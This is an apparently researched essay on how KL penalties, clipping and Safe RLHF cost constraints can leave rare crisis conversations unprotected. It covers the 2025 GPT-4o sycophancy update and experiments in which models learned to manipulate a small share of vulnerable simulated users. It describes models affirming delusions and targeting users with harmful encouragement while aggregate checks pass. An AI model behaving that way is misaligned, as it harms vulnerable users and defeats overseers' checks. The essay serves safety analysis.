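In one such experiment, Song and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. They compared DPO with a hybrid called HyPO, which adds a KL penalty measured on the model's own replies. The KL from the reference model was 44.9 with DPO and 27.1 with HyPO for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and 69.0 and 49.0 for one with 2.8 billion. HyPO's win rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4 was also four to six percentage points higher, so DPO had drifted further than good results required.

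*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) found a related problem in models that adjust sound settings on request. At low β, the DPO model often broke the required output format on unfamiliar requests. The paper attributes this to DPO training on only the two replies in each pair, which lets the probabilities of all other replies change without supervision. Online training avoided the problem because any badly formatted reply immediately received a reward of −1. A harmful crisis reply would not reliably be penalized this clearly, since a learned reward model might rate it well.

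HyPO would not help with missing crisis conversations either, because it draws its prompts from the preference dataset. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) defines the penalty over a prompt distribution separate from its fixed set of preference pairs, so a developer could in principle add crisis conversations to that distribution without collecting preference labels for them. The paper also warns that a KL limit does not cap the factor by which a reply's probability can increase. Song and colleagues calculate that this factor can be as large as exp(KL/π(y|x)). At a KL of 1 nat, a reply that the tuned model gives 1% of the time could have been up to e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the reference model.

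Thin coverage also affects the reward model, which developers train and test on averages too. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) defines a coverage coefficient, D, that limits the ratio of the error on any one prompt and reply to the root-mean-square error over the whole data distribution. Suppose a reward model overrates harmful crisis replies by 4 points and is otherwise perfect. At p = 0.0005 and a harmful rate of 1%, those replies make up five in a million of the reference model's replies. The root-mean-square error would be only about 0.009, and D would have to be about 450. An error large enough to raise the harmful rate from 1% to 36% could therefore go unnoticed in overall accuracy.

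### Clipping can cap the penalty

A few extreme log-ratios can destabilise a run, so developers commonly clip each one to between −τ and τ. Once a reply's log-ratio passes τ, making that reply even more likely no longer raises its penalty.

In the example with a reward advantage of 4, a harmful rate of 36% corresponds to a log-ratio of ln(0.36/0.01), or about 3.6. If the developer clips at τ = 3, the clipped objective is highest at a harmful rate of about 87%. If the code treats the clipped penalty as a fixed part of each reply's reward, training would instead settle at about 64%. A threshold of 4 or more would leave the rate at 36%. These figures treat all harmful replies as a single reply, and log-ratios for full replies can be much larger.

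*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* confirms the general concern. It bounds the error from clipping by β times the average amount cut off. This error does not shrink as the number of prompts or replies grows, and it can be large where a model often produces replies with extreme log-ratios. Clipping also reduces noise, which can justify some of this error, and the paper derives the threshold that best balances the two.

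A fixed clipping threshold treats common and rare conversations alike. But the paper's rule for choosing τ makes the penalty depend on frequency, because it clips a set proportion of the most extreme log-ratios. At 95% confidence, that proportion is about 12.5% for 1,024 prompts with eight replies each and about 1.3% for 100,000 prompts. Even 1.3% is roughly 25 times the assumed share of crisis conversations, so if tuning changed crisis replies drastically, all of their log-ratios could be clipped. A similar change in half of all conversations would raise the threshold, so the penalty would reflect much more of the change.

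### The form of the claim that survives

Rarity does not by itself weaken a KL penalty in a conversation. But when training on ordinary conversations changes parameters that also shape crisis replies, the penalty's resistance to that change shrinks as p, the share of crisis conversations, gets smaller. Small samples and missing conversations weaken the protection further, and so can clipping if its threshold depends on the mix of conversations.

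A reward that favours harmful replies in a crisis is a different problem, and it does damage however common or rare crises are. The catastrophic Goodhart result of Kwa and colleagues does not depend on rare conversations either. The 36% in the example came from a penalty working as intended. Raising β from 1 to 2 would cut that figure to about 7%, but it would also hold back useful learning in every other conversation.

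More crisis data affects the two problems differently. In the one-parameter model, where the harm spreads from ordinary conversations, raising the crisis share from 0.1% to 1% cuts the crisis KL from 41 nats to 12. Where the crisis reward is wrong, the same change leaves the 36% unchanged and may only help training reach it sooner. Before adding crisis conversations, a developer would therefore need to check whether the reward model scores safe replies to them above harmful ones.

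## Why a limit on expected harm can be met while crisis replies fail

Unlike the KL penalty, an expected-cost constraint distinguishes harmful changes from improvements, because it limits a score for harm. But it limits only the average score over the prompt distribution, so a model can satisfy it while replying harmfully in every crisis conversation.

### How Safe RLHF works

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this kind of constraint to language model tuning. Annotators ranked replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and a safe reply had to pose no risk in any of 14 categories. One category is self-harm, but none covers encouraging a delusion or a manic plan.

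The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the labels train a separate cost model, c, which minimises

−log σ( c(x, y_worse) − c(x, y_better) ) − log σ( s_worse · c(x, y_worse) ) − log σ( s_better · c(x, y_better) )

where s is +1 for a reply labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term ranks the two replies. The other two push harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below it, so costs have a natural zero, which rewards lack.

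Dai and colleagues first wrote down the goal they really wanted, which was to maximise reward with c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every reply. Because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that, they settled for an average:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

A multiplier, λ, enforces the limit d. Training maximises E[r] − λ(E[c] − d), along with the usual KL penalty, and regularly adjusts λ:

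ln λ_(k+1) = ln λ_k + α λ_k (E[c] − d)

The code estimates E[c] from a moving average of recent costs. Starting from λ = 1, with the step size α = 0.04 used in the later rounds, λ rises to about 1.08 if the average cost is 2 points above the limit and falls to about 0.92 if it is 2 points below.

Over three rounds of this training, the share of harmful replies from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the team's evaluation prompts. Fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, balanced helpfulness and safety less well. These results are good evidence that the method works when harmful requests are common, since the first round's prompts came mainly from safety datasets and later rounds added deliberate attacks. They are much weaker evidence that it works for a kind of conversation that hardly occurs in training. The experiments also covered only single-turn exchanges,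 whereas a delusion may build up over many turns.

### Safety compensation

Because costs can be negative, a very safe reply can offset an unsafe one in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's replies to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second reply is unsafe.

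Because crisis conversations are rare, a tiny improvement in ordinary replies can offset much worse crisis replies. If ordinary replies have an average cost of −10 and every crisis reply has a cost of +5, the overall average at p = 0.0005 is −9.99, far below even the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds. If the cost of crisis replies rose by another 20 points, lowering the average cost of ordinary replies by 0.01 would cancel the effect, and a slightly more cautious tone in travel advice might be enough to do that.

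To test whether compensation happens in practice, Peng and colleagues chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already acceptable, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not improve safety further, but a version that counted only positive costs reduced the number of unsafe replies. In a supplementary comparison, about a third of the replies in each batch were still unsafe late in Safe RLHF training.

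The team selected those prompts to expose the problem, so the "nearly half" figure shows how large compensation can be, not how large it usually is. Their results on a standard test set better indicate its usual size. A Safe RLHF model built on Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.5, yet 9.4% of its replies were unsafe, meaning their cost was above zero. A model built on Llama 3.2 3B had an average cost of −6.9, and 23% of its replies were unsafe. None of these figures is specific to crisis conversations.

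### Frequency weighting

A developer could remove the credit by giving every harmful reply a cost of 1 and every other reply a cost of 0. The average cost is then the share of replies that are harmful, and a limit of 0.001 allows one harmful reply in a thousand. At p = 0.0005, a model that fails in every crisis conversation adds only 0.0005 to the average, which is half the limit.

This defect is frequency weighting, and it remains even though no reply can have a negative harm score that offsets another reply's harm. As with KL, the harmful rate in crisis conversations can be as high as d/p. To guarantee a rate of at most 5%, the developer would need a limit of 0.000025, or one harmful reply in 40,000.

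Checking such a limit would be hard. Even with a perfect judge, the developer would need about 120,000 sampled replies with no harmful ones to be 95% confident that the limit was met. If the judge were a cost model that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, the measured average would be 400 times the limit. The cost models in *Safe RLHF* classified 85% to 96% of replies correctly. At that accuracy, the measured average would mostly reflect mistakes about ordinary conversations.

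When the measured average stays below the limit, λ falls. In the example with a limit of 0.001, E[c] − d is −0.0005, so every update lowers λ. With α = 0.04, λ would take about 50,000 updates to fall from 1 to 0.5, though a developer would presumably choose a larger step for costs this small. As λ approaches zero, the constraint stops affecting training, and only the reward and the KL penalty determine crisis replies. In the earlier example, a reward advantage of 4 points raised the harmful rate in crisis conversations to 36%. That adds only 0.00018 to the average cost, so the limit would not prevent it.

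Replacing the adjustable multiplier with a fixed one does not help. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed λ and subtracts λ · max(E[c] − d, 0) from the reward. The paper proves that a large enough λ keeps any excess over the limit small. But the penalty is zero whenever average harm is within the limit, so in the example it would be zero from the start.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe the same problem in simulated robots whose costs are never negative. In their example, a policy has zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, and λ changes exactly as it would if every episode had a cost of 10. In one of their navigation tasks, policies trained with a standard method had a mean cost of 19, but a mean of 139 over the worst tenth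 of episodes.

Tighter limits gave mixed results. In a hazardous navigation task, stronger constraints drove the reward towards zero, while the harm score for the worst tenth was still above about 130. In two locomotion tasks, training with lower limits brought the worst tenth within the original limit without a collapse in reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tightening works when a policy can reliably be both safe and successful. Chatbots may be closer to that case, since replying well to someone in crisis need not make a model worse at planning holidays. But a developer would still have to measure compliance with an extremely small limit.

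### One exchange rate for every conversation

An expected-cost constraint can also under-protect crisis conversations when the limit does bind. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derive the optimum for a tabular model. In the notation used here, it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( [r(x, y) − λ c(x, y)] / β ) / Z(x)

A single λ applies to all conversations, so one point of cost always offsets λ points of reward. The right λ is the non-negative value that minimises

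D(λ) = β · E_x ln[ E_{y∼π_ref} exp( [r(x, y) − λ( c(x, y) − d )] / β ) ]

Crisis conversations have a weight of only p in the outer average. Their failures therefore barely change λ, even though λ determines how strongly training discourages those failures.

In an example with β = 1, harmful replies have a harm score of 1 and the limit on expected harm is 1%. The reference model replies harmfully 1% of the time in both ordinary and crisis conversations. The reward model scores harmful replies 1 point above other replies in ordinary conversations and 4 points above them in a crisis.

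| Share of crisis conversations | λ | Harmful replies in ordinary conversations | Harmful replies in crisis conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.01 | 0.99% | 17% |
| 1% | 1.15 | 0.86% | 15% |
| 10% | 2.03 | 0.36% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 3.35 | 0.10% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 4.00 | none occur | 1.0% |

The overall harmful rate is 1% in every row. When crisis conversations make up 0.05% of the total, λ is almost exactly what it would be without them, and it cancels only a quarter of the reward advantage that harmful replies have in crisis conversations. As with a fixed KL budget, the mix of conversations affects the optimum even for a tabular model, here by changing λ.

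A developer could compensate by giving harmful crisis replies a higher cost. Raising the cost from 1 to 5 would reduce their rate in the first row from 17% to about 0.4%. This works only while the limit binds, because otherwise λ is zero and the cost has no effect.

It also requires costs that measure severity, which the scores in *Safe RLHF* do not. Under the paper's training loss, σ(c) is the predicted probability that an annotator would consider a reply more harmful than a borderline one. A cost of 5 therefore means that this probability is about 99%, not that the harm is five times as severe as at a cost of 1. A crude insult could easily receive a higher cost than a gentle reply that confirms a delusion.

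Pandit and colleagues also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. It rated a refusal that called the requested act "dangerous and unethical" as unsafe. Such a cost model might penalise a supportive reply that asks directly about suicide and miss a harmful one that uses only warm language.

### What high confidence adds

Another weakness of Safe RLHF is that training estimates the average cost from samples, so a model can appear to meet the limit when its true average exceeds it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-step method that makes this less likely.

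During training, they replace the average with a pessimistic estimate:

mean cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ d

K grows with the required confidence and shrinks as the samples get larger. With their settings and 128 replies per training step, it would be about 0.5. After training, they run the model on held-out prompts (4,000 in the main experiments) and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model.

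The pessimistic estimate gives some protection against safety compensation, because offsetting costs increase the standard deviation. If a model's costs are −10 half the time and +5 half the time, the mean is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. With K = 0.5, the estimate is +1.25, which is above a limit of zero. But this protection requires unsafe replies to be common. If ordinary costs average −10 with a standard deviation of 5, and every crisis reply costs about +5, the crisis failures raise the estimate by only about 0.013, to −7.49.

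The formal guarantee comes from the held-out test. With the tolerance set at 10%, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose expected cost exceeds the limit. The guarantee therefore applies to the average cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) confirms this by calling the method a "high-confidence expected-cost" constraint, and proposes comparing whole cost distributions instead.

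Estimating average harm with more confidence does not change how little weight rare conversations get in that average. In the earlier example, harm is scored 0 or 1, the limit is 0.001, and the model fails in every crisis conversation. A test on 4,000 prompts would include two such conversations on average. With exactly two failures, the upper bound on average harm is about 0.00095, so the model passes. Because the number of crisis conversations in the test varies by chance, the model would pass about two times in three. With 100,000 prompts, it would pass almost every time. Passing is the correct result, because the model's true average harm is 0.0005, which is below the limit.

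The test is also less reliable for rare failures than its stated confidence level. It assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when only two failures are expected. If a sample contains no failures, the standard deviation and the upper bound are both zero, whatever the true failure rate. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that does not assume normality. With it, certifying a limit of 0.001 would take at least 1.15 million prompts, even if none of them produced a failure.

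The method did well at its intended purpose. In 30 trials with a small model, it never returned a model that exceeded the limit. Thirty is about the fewest trials that can support a failure rate below 10%. In single runs with Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the high-confidence version met all five. A GPT-4o mini judge rated the high-confidence version's replies better for harmlessness in 46% of 100 comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 29%. These are worthwhile improvements in overall safety, but they do not show how either model would reply to someone in crisis.

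Chittepu and colleagues add that their guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in testing and deployment. They note that harmful prompts that are rare in training may become common in deployment. If a developer put the model from the binary example into a wellness app where 5% of conversations involved a crisis, the model's average cost would be at least 0.05, or 50 times the certified limit.

### The case for an average

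Despite these problems, limiting average harm remains standard. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) defines Safe RLHF with such a limit, and *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) builds on the same formulation.

A limit on expected harm is attractive mainly because developers can optimise under it with familiar tools, since for any fixed λ, r − λc is just another reward. Huang and colleagues show that if some model can meet the limit with room to spare, maximising this combined reward with the right λ solves the original constrained problem. Because D(λ) is convex, developers can find λ from the reference model's replies before training starts, and then train only once. Huang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with 1,000 prompts. A random sample of that size would often contain no crisis conversation, and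 λ would then not reflect crisis replies.

A strict limit on every reply loses these advantages and may be unattainable. A language model gives every string some probability, so it can never rule out a harmful reply. Peng and colleagues favour stricter constraints, but still describe finding a model that satisfies them on every reply as "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)". They also expect that the mathematical result that makes the average convenient will not hold for a strict limit. Pandit and colleagues defend the average because a limit on each reply would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization", in which training concentrates on whichever reply has the highest cost. If the cost model misjudges one reply in seven, the reply it scores highest may well be harmless.

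There is also an ethical argument for using the average, but it depends on costs that reflect how bad each harm is. If all harmful replies are equally bad, a single exchange rate between harm and reward prevents as many of them as possible for a given loss of reward, and extra protection for crisis conversations would mean more harm elsewhere or less helpful replies. But a reply that encourages someone to attempt suicide is far worse than most of what a cost model flags, and scores trained on annotators' comparisons do not capture that difference.

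The practical objections to limiting harm in every reply apply much less to a separate limit on average harm in crisis conversations. The formulation of Huang and colleagues already allows several constraints, each with its own multiplier λ. One constraint could count only harm in crisis conversations, so failures there would raise its λ however rare they were in the overall mix.

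## Why preference rewards can favour agreeing with a user in crisis

The KL penalty and the limit on expected harm both restrict how much the reward can change the model. In most conversations, training on the reward improves the model's replies. In a crisis, it may make the model more likely to agree with the user, because people often like replies that take their side, and a reward model trained on such judgements can score a reply that affirms a delusion above one that gently questions it. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens and trace the cause to the people who judge the replies.

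### The covariance condition

Let g(x, y) measure some behavior in a reply. Here it is 1 if the reply agrees with a false belief that the user has expressed and 0 if it does not. Since the optimum π* is π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z(x), the tuned average of g is the reference average of g · exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is itself the reference average of exp(r/β), so subtracting the reference average of g leaves a covariance:

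E_{y∼π*} g − E_{y∼π_ref} g = Cov_{y∼π_ref}( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z(x)

This is Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues in the notation used here. Their β is the inverse of this one, so a large β in their paper means a weak penalty. Since Z(x) is positive, the change in agreement has the same sign as the covariance. Tuning raises agreement if agreeing replies tend to have a higher exp(r/β) than the reference model's other replies, and lowers it if they tend to have a lower one.

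Suppose a user is convinced that a newsreader is sending them private messages. The reference model affirms this in 10% of its replies and gently questions it in 90%. The reward model gives every affirming reply 2 points and every questioning reply 1 point. With β = 1:

Z = 0.1 · e² + 0.9 · e¹ = 3.19

covariance = 0.1 · 0.9 · (e² − e¹) = 0.42

change = 0.42 / 3.19 = 0.13

Tuning therefore raises the share of affirming replies from 10% to 23%. A larger β would shrink the increase, but no finite β would remove it.

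When the penalty is strong compared with the rewards, a simpler condition is enough. exp(r/β) is then close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately

q · (1 − q) · (mean reward of agreeing replies − mean reward of other replies) / β

where q is the reference model's rate of agreement. Only the gap between the two mean rewards now affects the direction. At β = 10, this approximation gives an increase of 0.90 percentage points in the example, and the exact figure is 0.94. At β = 1 it gives 9 points instead of 13.

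With a weaker penalty, tuning can favour the kind of reply with the lower mean score, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest-scoring replies. Suppose that nine in ten affirming replies score 0.5, but one in ten is so warm and enthusiastic that it scores 4. Affirming replies then average 0.85 points, less than the 1 point for questioning replies.

| β | Affirming replies after tuning, if all score 2 | Affirming replies after tuning, if most score 0.5 and one in ten scores 4 |
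|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 23% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 82% |

A developer who compared only the average scores in the last column would conclude that the reward model was safe for this user. That would be correct at β = 10, but at β = 0.5 the few enthusiastic replies dominate. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which the average scores favour agreement but a few very highly rated corrections outweigh that difference.

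Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula has predicted changes in behaviour fairly well in robotics. *CriticHack* (2026) applied it to training robot policies, and across 26 settings its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in how often the robot handled the wrong object.

### Sycophancy as an average

Theorem 1 holds for each conversation separately, but Shapira and colleagues define a model's sycophancy as its average rate of agreement over a set of prompts that express false beliefs. Such a set can mix trivial mistakes with dangerous ones. Suppose 990 prompts express factual misconceptions and ten express delusions. If tuning lowers agreement with the misconceptions from 20% to 18% and raises agreement with the delusions from 10% to 90%, measured sycophancy falls from 19.9% to 18.7%.

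A developer can avoid this by measuring delusions separately, since the definition works for any set of false-belief prompts. The definition fits other crises less well, because someone who says that life is not worth living, for example, has not made a factual mistake that a reply could correct. The covariance formula still applies, since g can stand for any harmful feature of a reply, but someone has to define and detect that feature.

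### How biased judgements create the gap

Optimisation can amplify a preference for agreement but does not create it. Shapira and colleagues therefore look for its source in the comparisons that train the reward model. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can move the two groups' scores apart. For each such pair, let P be the probability that an annotator prefers the agreeing reply. The bias for that prompt is

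B(x) = average of ln[ P/(1 − P) ] over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply

With unlimited data, and preferences that fit the logistic formula used to train reward models, the mean reward gap equals B(x). The one-point gap in the newsreader example corresponds to annotators preferring the affirming reply 73% of the time. A 60–40 preference gives a gap of only 0.41, but small gaps matter when β is small. At β = 0.05, a run that reached the optimum would give the affirming reply more than 99% of the time.

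The gap B(x) can be negative even when annotators prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose they choose the affirming reply 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs. In the remaining tenth, the affirming reply also encourages something dangerous, and they choose it only 2% of the time. They still prefer affirmation in 54% of comparisons overall, but B(x) is −0.02, because near-unanimous rejections have large negative log-odds. Annotators who firmly reject the worst replies can therefore offset a mild general preference for agreement on average, but the mild affirmations may still become more common under a weak penalty.

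When preferences do not fit the logistic formula, the reward model makes errors, so the gap can differ from B(x). Shapira and colleagues give an example with four replies in which B(x) is 0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07. They prove that a large enough bias always produces a positive gap. If all the true and fitted probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones are wrong by two percentage points on average, the gap is at least B(x) − 0.22. A uniform 60–40 preference would then give a gap of at least 0.18.

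Annotators might prefer agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. They did not test this, but it is worrying for crisis conversations. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect judgements from the person who wrote the message, and someone in a delusional state is badly placed to notice that a reply has affirmed a delusion.

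Using several annotators per comparison may not help. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), biases from shared working conditions can be correlated across annotators, so the usual check that annotators agree does not remove them.

### Whether people do prefer agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants on how people react when a chatbot takes their side. Some participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read one reply. Others discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. Participants rated replies that endorsed their behaviour about 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that did not, and said they were about 13% more likely to return to the chatbot. The endorsements also left them more convinced that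 they were right and less willing to apologise.

The participants were American adults with ordinary disputes, so the size of the effect in a crisis is unknown. The experiments also had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as implicit approval, which suggests that a chatbot can sometimes affirm a delusion even when it declines to comment on it.

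Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Interactions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average when they had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and also when the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on the model's advice in ways that conflicted with their own values, and often said they regretted it. Users thus seem to give lower ratings when they notice harm, and a person who has come to believe something false usually has not noticed. The comparison is limited because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

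Preference datasets give a more mixed picture. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge how validating each reply was in three of these datasets, and whether the user's claim deserved validation. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was the more validating one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. Agreement was often appropriate where the preference for it was strongest, as with correct factual claims.

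That weakens the claim that annotators consistently reward flattery, but the averages hide large differences between datasets. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin in favour of validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Higher stakes raised the margin in Chatbot Arena from 7.8 to 16.3 points and lowered it in HH-RLHF from 12.5 to 2.9. None of these categories isolates crisis conversations, but whether a dataset would teach a reward model to affirm someone in crisis probably depends a good deal on who judged the replies and what they were asked to do.

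### What reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues tested reward models directly, using factual questions from SycophancyEval, a benchmark for excessive agreement. They introduced bias in two ways. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one, while adding that they were "really not sure". In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. Most of the questions came from TriviaQA (1,000 prompts for each kind of bias) and TruthfulQA (817), with another 254 from AQuA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems.

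For each prompt they generated 128 replies, instructing the model to support the user in 64 of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. In one prompt, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat and guessed that it can. The supportive replies confirmed the guess and the accurate ones corrected it. Three public reward models then scored the replies: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), an OpenLLaMA model (3 billion) and Beaver (7 billion).

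The reward favoured correction on most prompts, but agreeing replies had the higher mean reward on roughly 30% to 40%. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar for all three reward models despite their different sizes. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey of evaluation failures, therefore describes the work as showing that the direction of the shift depends on bias in the comparison data, not that preference tuning always increases sycophancy.

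The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style. The two sets of instructions probably produced different tones as well as different answers, and the experiment did not control for length or warmth. If the reward models gave higher scores to an encouraging tone, some of the gap would come from tone rather than agreement. The distinction may matter less for a user in crisis, since a reward for encouragement could also favour affirming a delusion.

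To see whether the gap predicts behaviour, Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction. They then applied best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward score. They sampled from a version of Llama 3 that had been fine-tuned on example replies but not trained with reinforcement learning. As N grew, agreement with the user's mistake rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

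They also compared that model with a version trained further with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and the PPO version agreed with users' mistakes more often. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because it comes from a single pair of models and such training changes many things. The result is compatible with a reward that favours correction on most prompts, since large shifts on a minority of prompts can outweigh small ones elsewhere.

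The reward models in these tests were small and fairly old. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four newer ones and a DeBERTa model. They kept only questions that each reward model could answer correctly without a suggestion from the user, then added a wrong one. The newer models did better than the DeBERTa model, which favoured the user's wrong answer in 63% of cases, but they still did so in 24% to 58%.

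Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by deleting the direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponded to agreement. This worked for simpler biases, such as a preference for longer replies, but for agreement it could not reduce support for wrong suggestions without reducing support for right ones or causing other problems. Any remedy that subtracts agreement from the reward, including the correction Shapira and colleagues derive, therefore needs a reliable way to tell when agreement is wrong.

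A test at Anthropic was closer to crisis conversations and produced a less alarming result. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 synthetic conversations designed to tempt a model into replies that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Picking from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply was problematic. The reward model evidently lacked the bias found in raw user ratings, but it didn't provide much protection either. The AI grader that classified the replies was noisy, which could have hidden a modest effect in either direction.

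### AI judges can have the same bias

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or other AI models, since the bias begins with people. But written rules can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenged the user's position. The instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

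The team then trained Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps with an AI judge that followed these instructions. For each of 20 values, they compared the result with a run whose judge rewarded the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the judge rewarded the value and 36.9% when it rewarded the opposite. The largest difference, six percentage points, was for supportiveness.

These effects are modest, and the researchers picked the values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. For 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. Still, a developer would naturally ask for supportiveness and empathy in a reply to someone in distress. A developer who tells a judge to reward these qualities would also need to tell it that a supportive reply can disagree with the user.

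### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update in which the model praised a user for feeling like a god and a prophet is the best-documented case of a change in rewards making a widely used chatbot more agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behavior. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

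The mean-gap condition suggests how a moderate change in weights could have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an affirming reply 1 point below a questioning one, while the ratings signal scores it 3 points above. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the combined gap is −0.6, so tuning discourages affirmation. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the gap is +0.2, so tuning encourages it. This invented example shows that the total reward can favour the wrong reply even when the primary signal still favours the right one.

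Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and in an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results, and later said this was "the wrong call".

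The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

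The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so if users tend to approve of agreement, a model trained towards their approval will also do well in the test. The test was also poorly suited to detecting problems in crisis conversations, because they are rare. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test on 10,000 people would include about seven such users.

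Rarity explains only part of the failure. The update made the model more agreeable in general, including in common conversations that the tests covered well. The tests missed the change mainly because they did not measure sycophancy, and a larger sample of users would not have fixed that.

The episode is good evidence that a harmful shift can occur even when aggregate measures are favourable, but it does not show whether a regularizer under-protected users in crisis. OpenAI discusses reward signals, evaluations and the decision to launch, but does not mention a KL penalty or any other regularizer. Outsiders do not know whether the run used one, how large β was, or how far replies in crisis conversations moved from the reference model.

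## Experiments in which a small share of users reward harmful replies

Researchers can recreate a situation like the GPT-4o update on a small scale and measure how replies to vulnerable users change. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to do something harmful. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while replying properly to the rest. The paper was first posted in November 2024, five months before the GPT-4o update, as *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

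### Training on thumbs-up ratings

The team used a repeated form of KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), a method from *KTO* (2024). Unlike DPO, which compares two replies to the same message, KTO needs only one reply and a label such as thumbs up or thumbs down, the kind of feedback chatbot users give. Training makes approved replies more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to a reference model.

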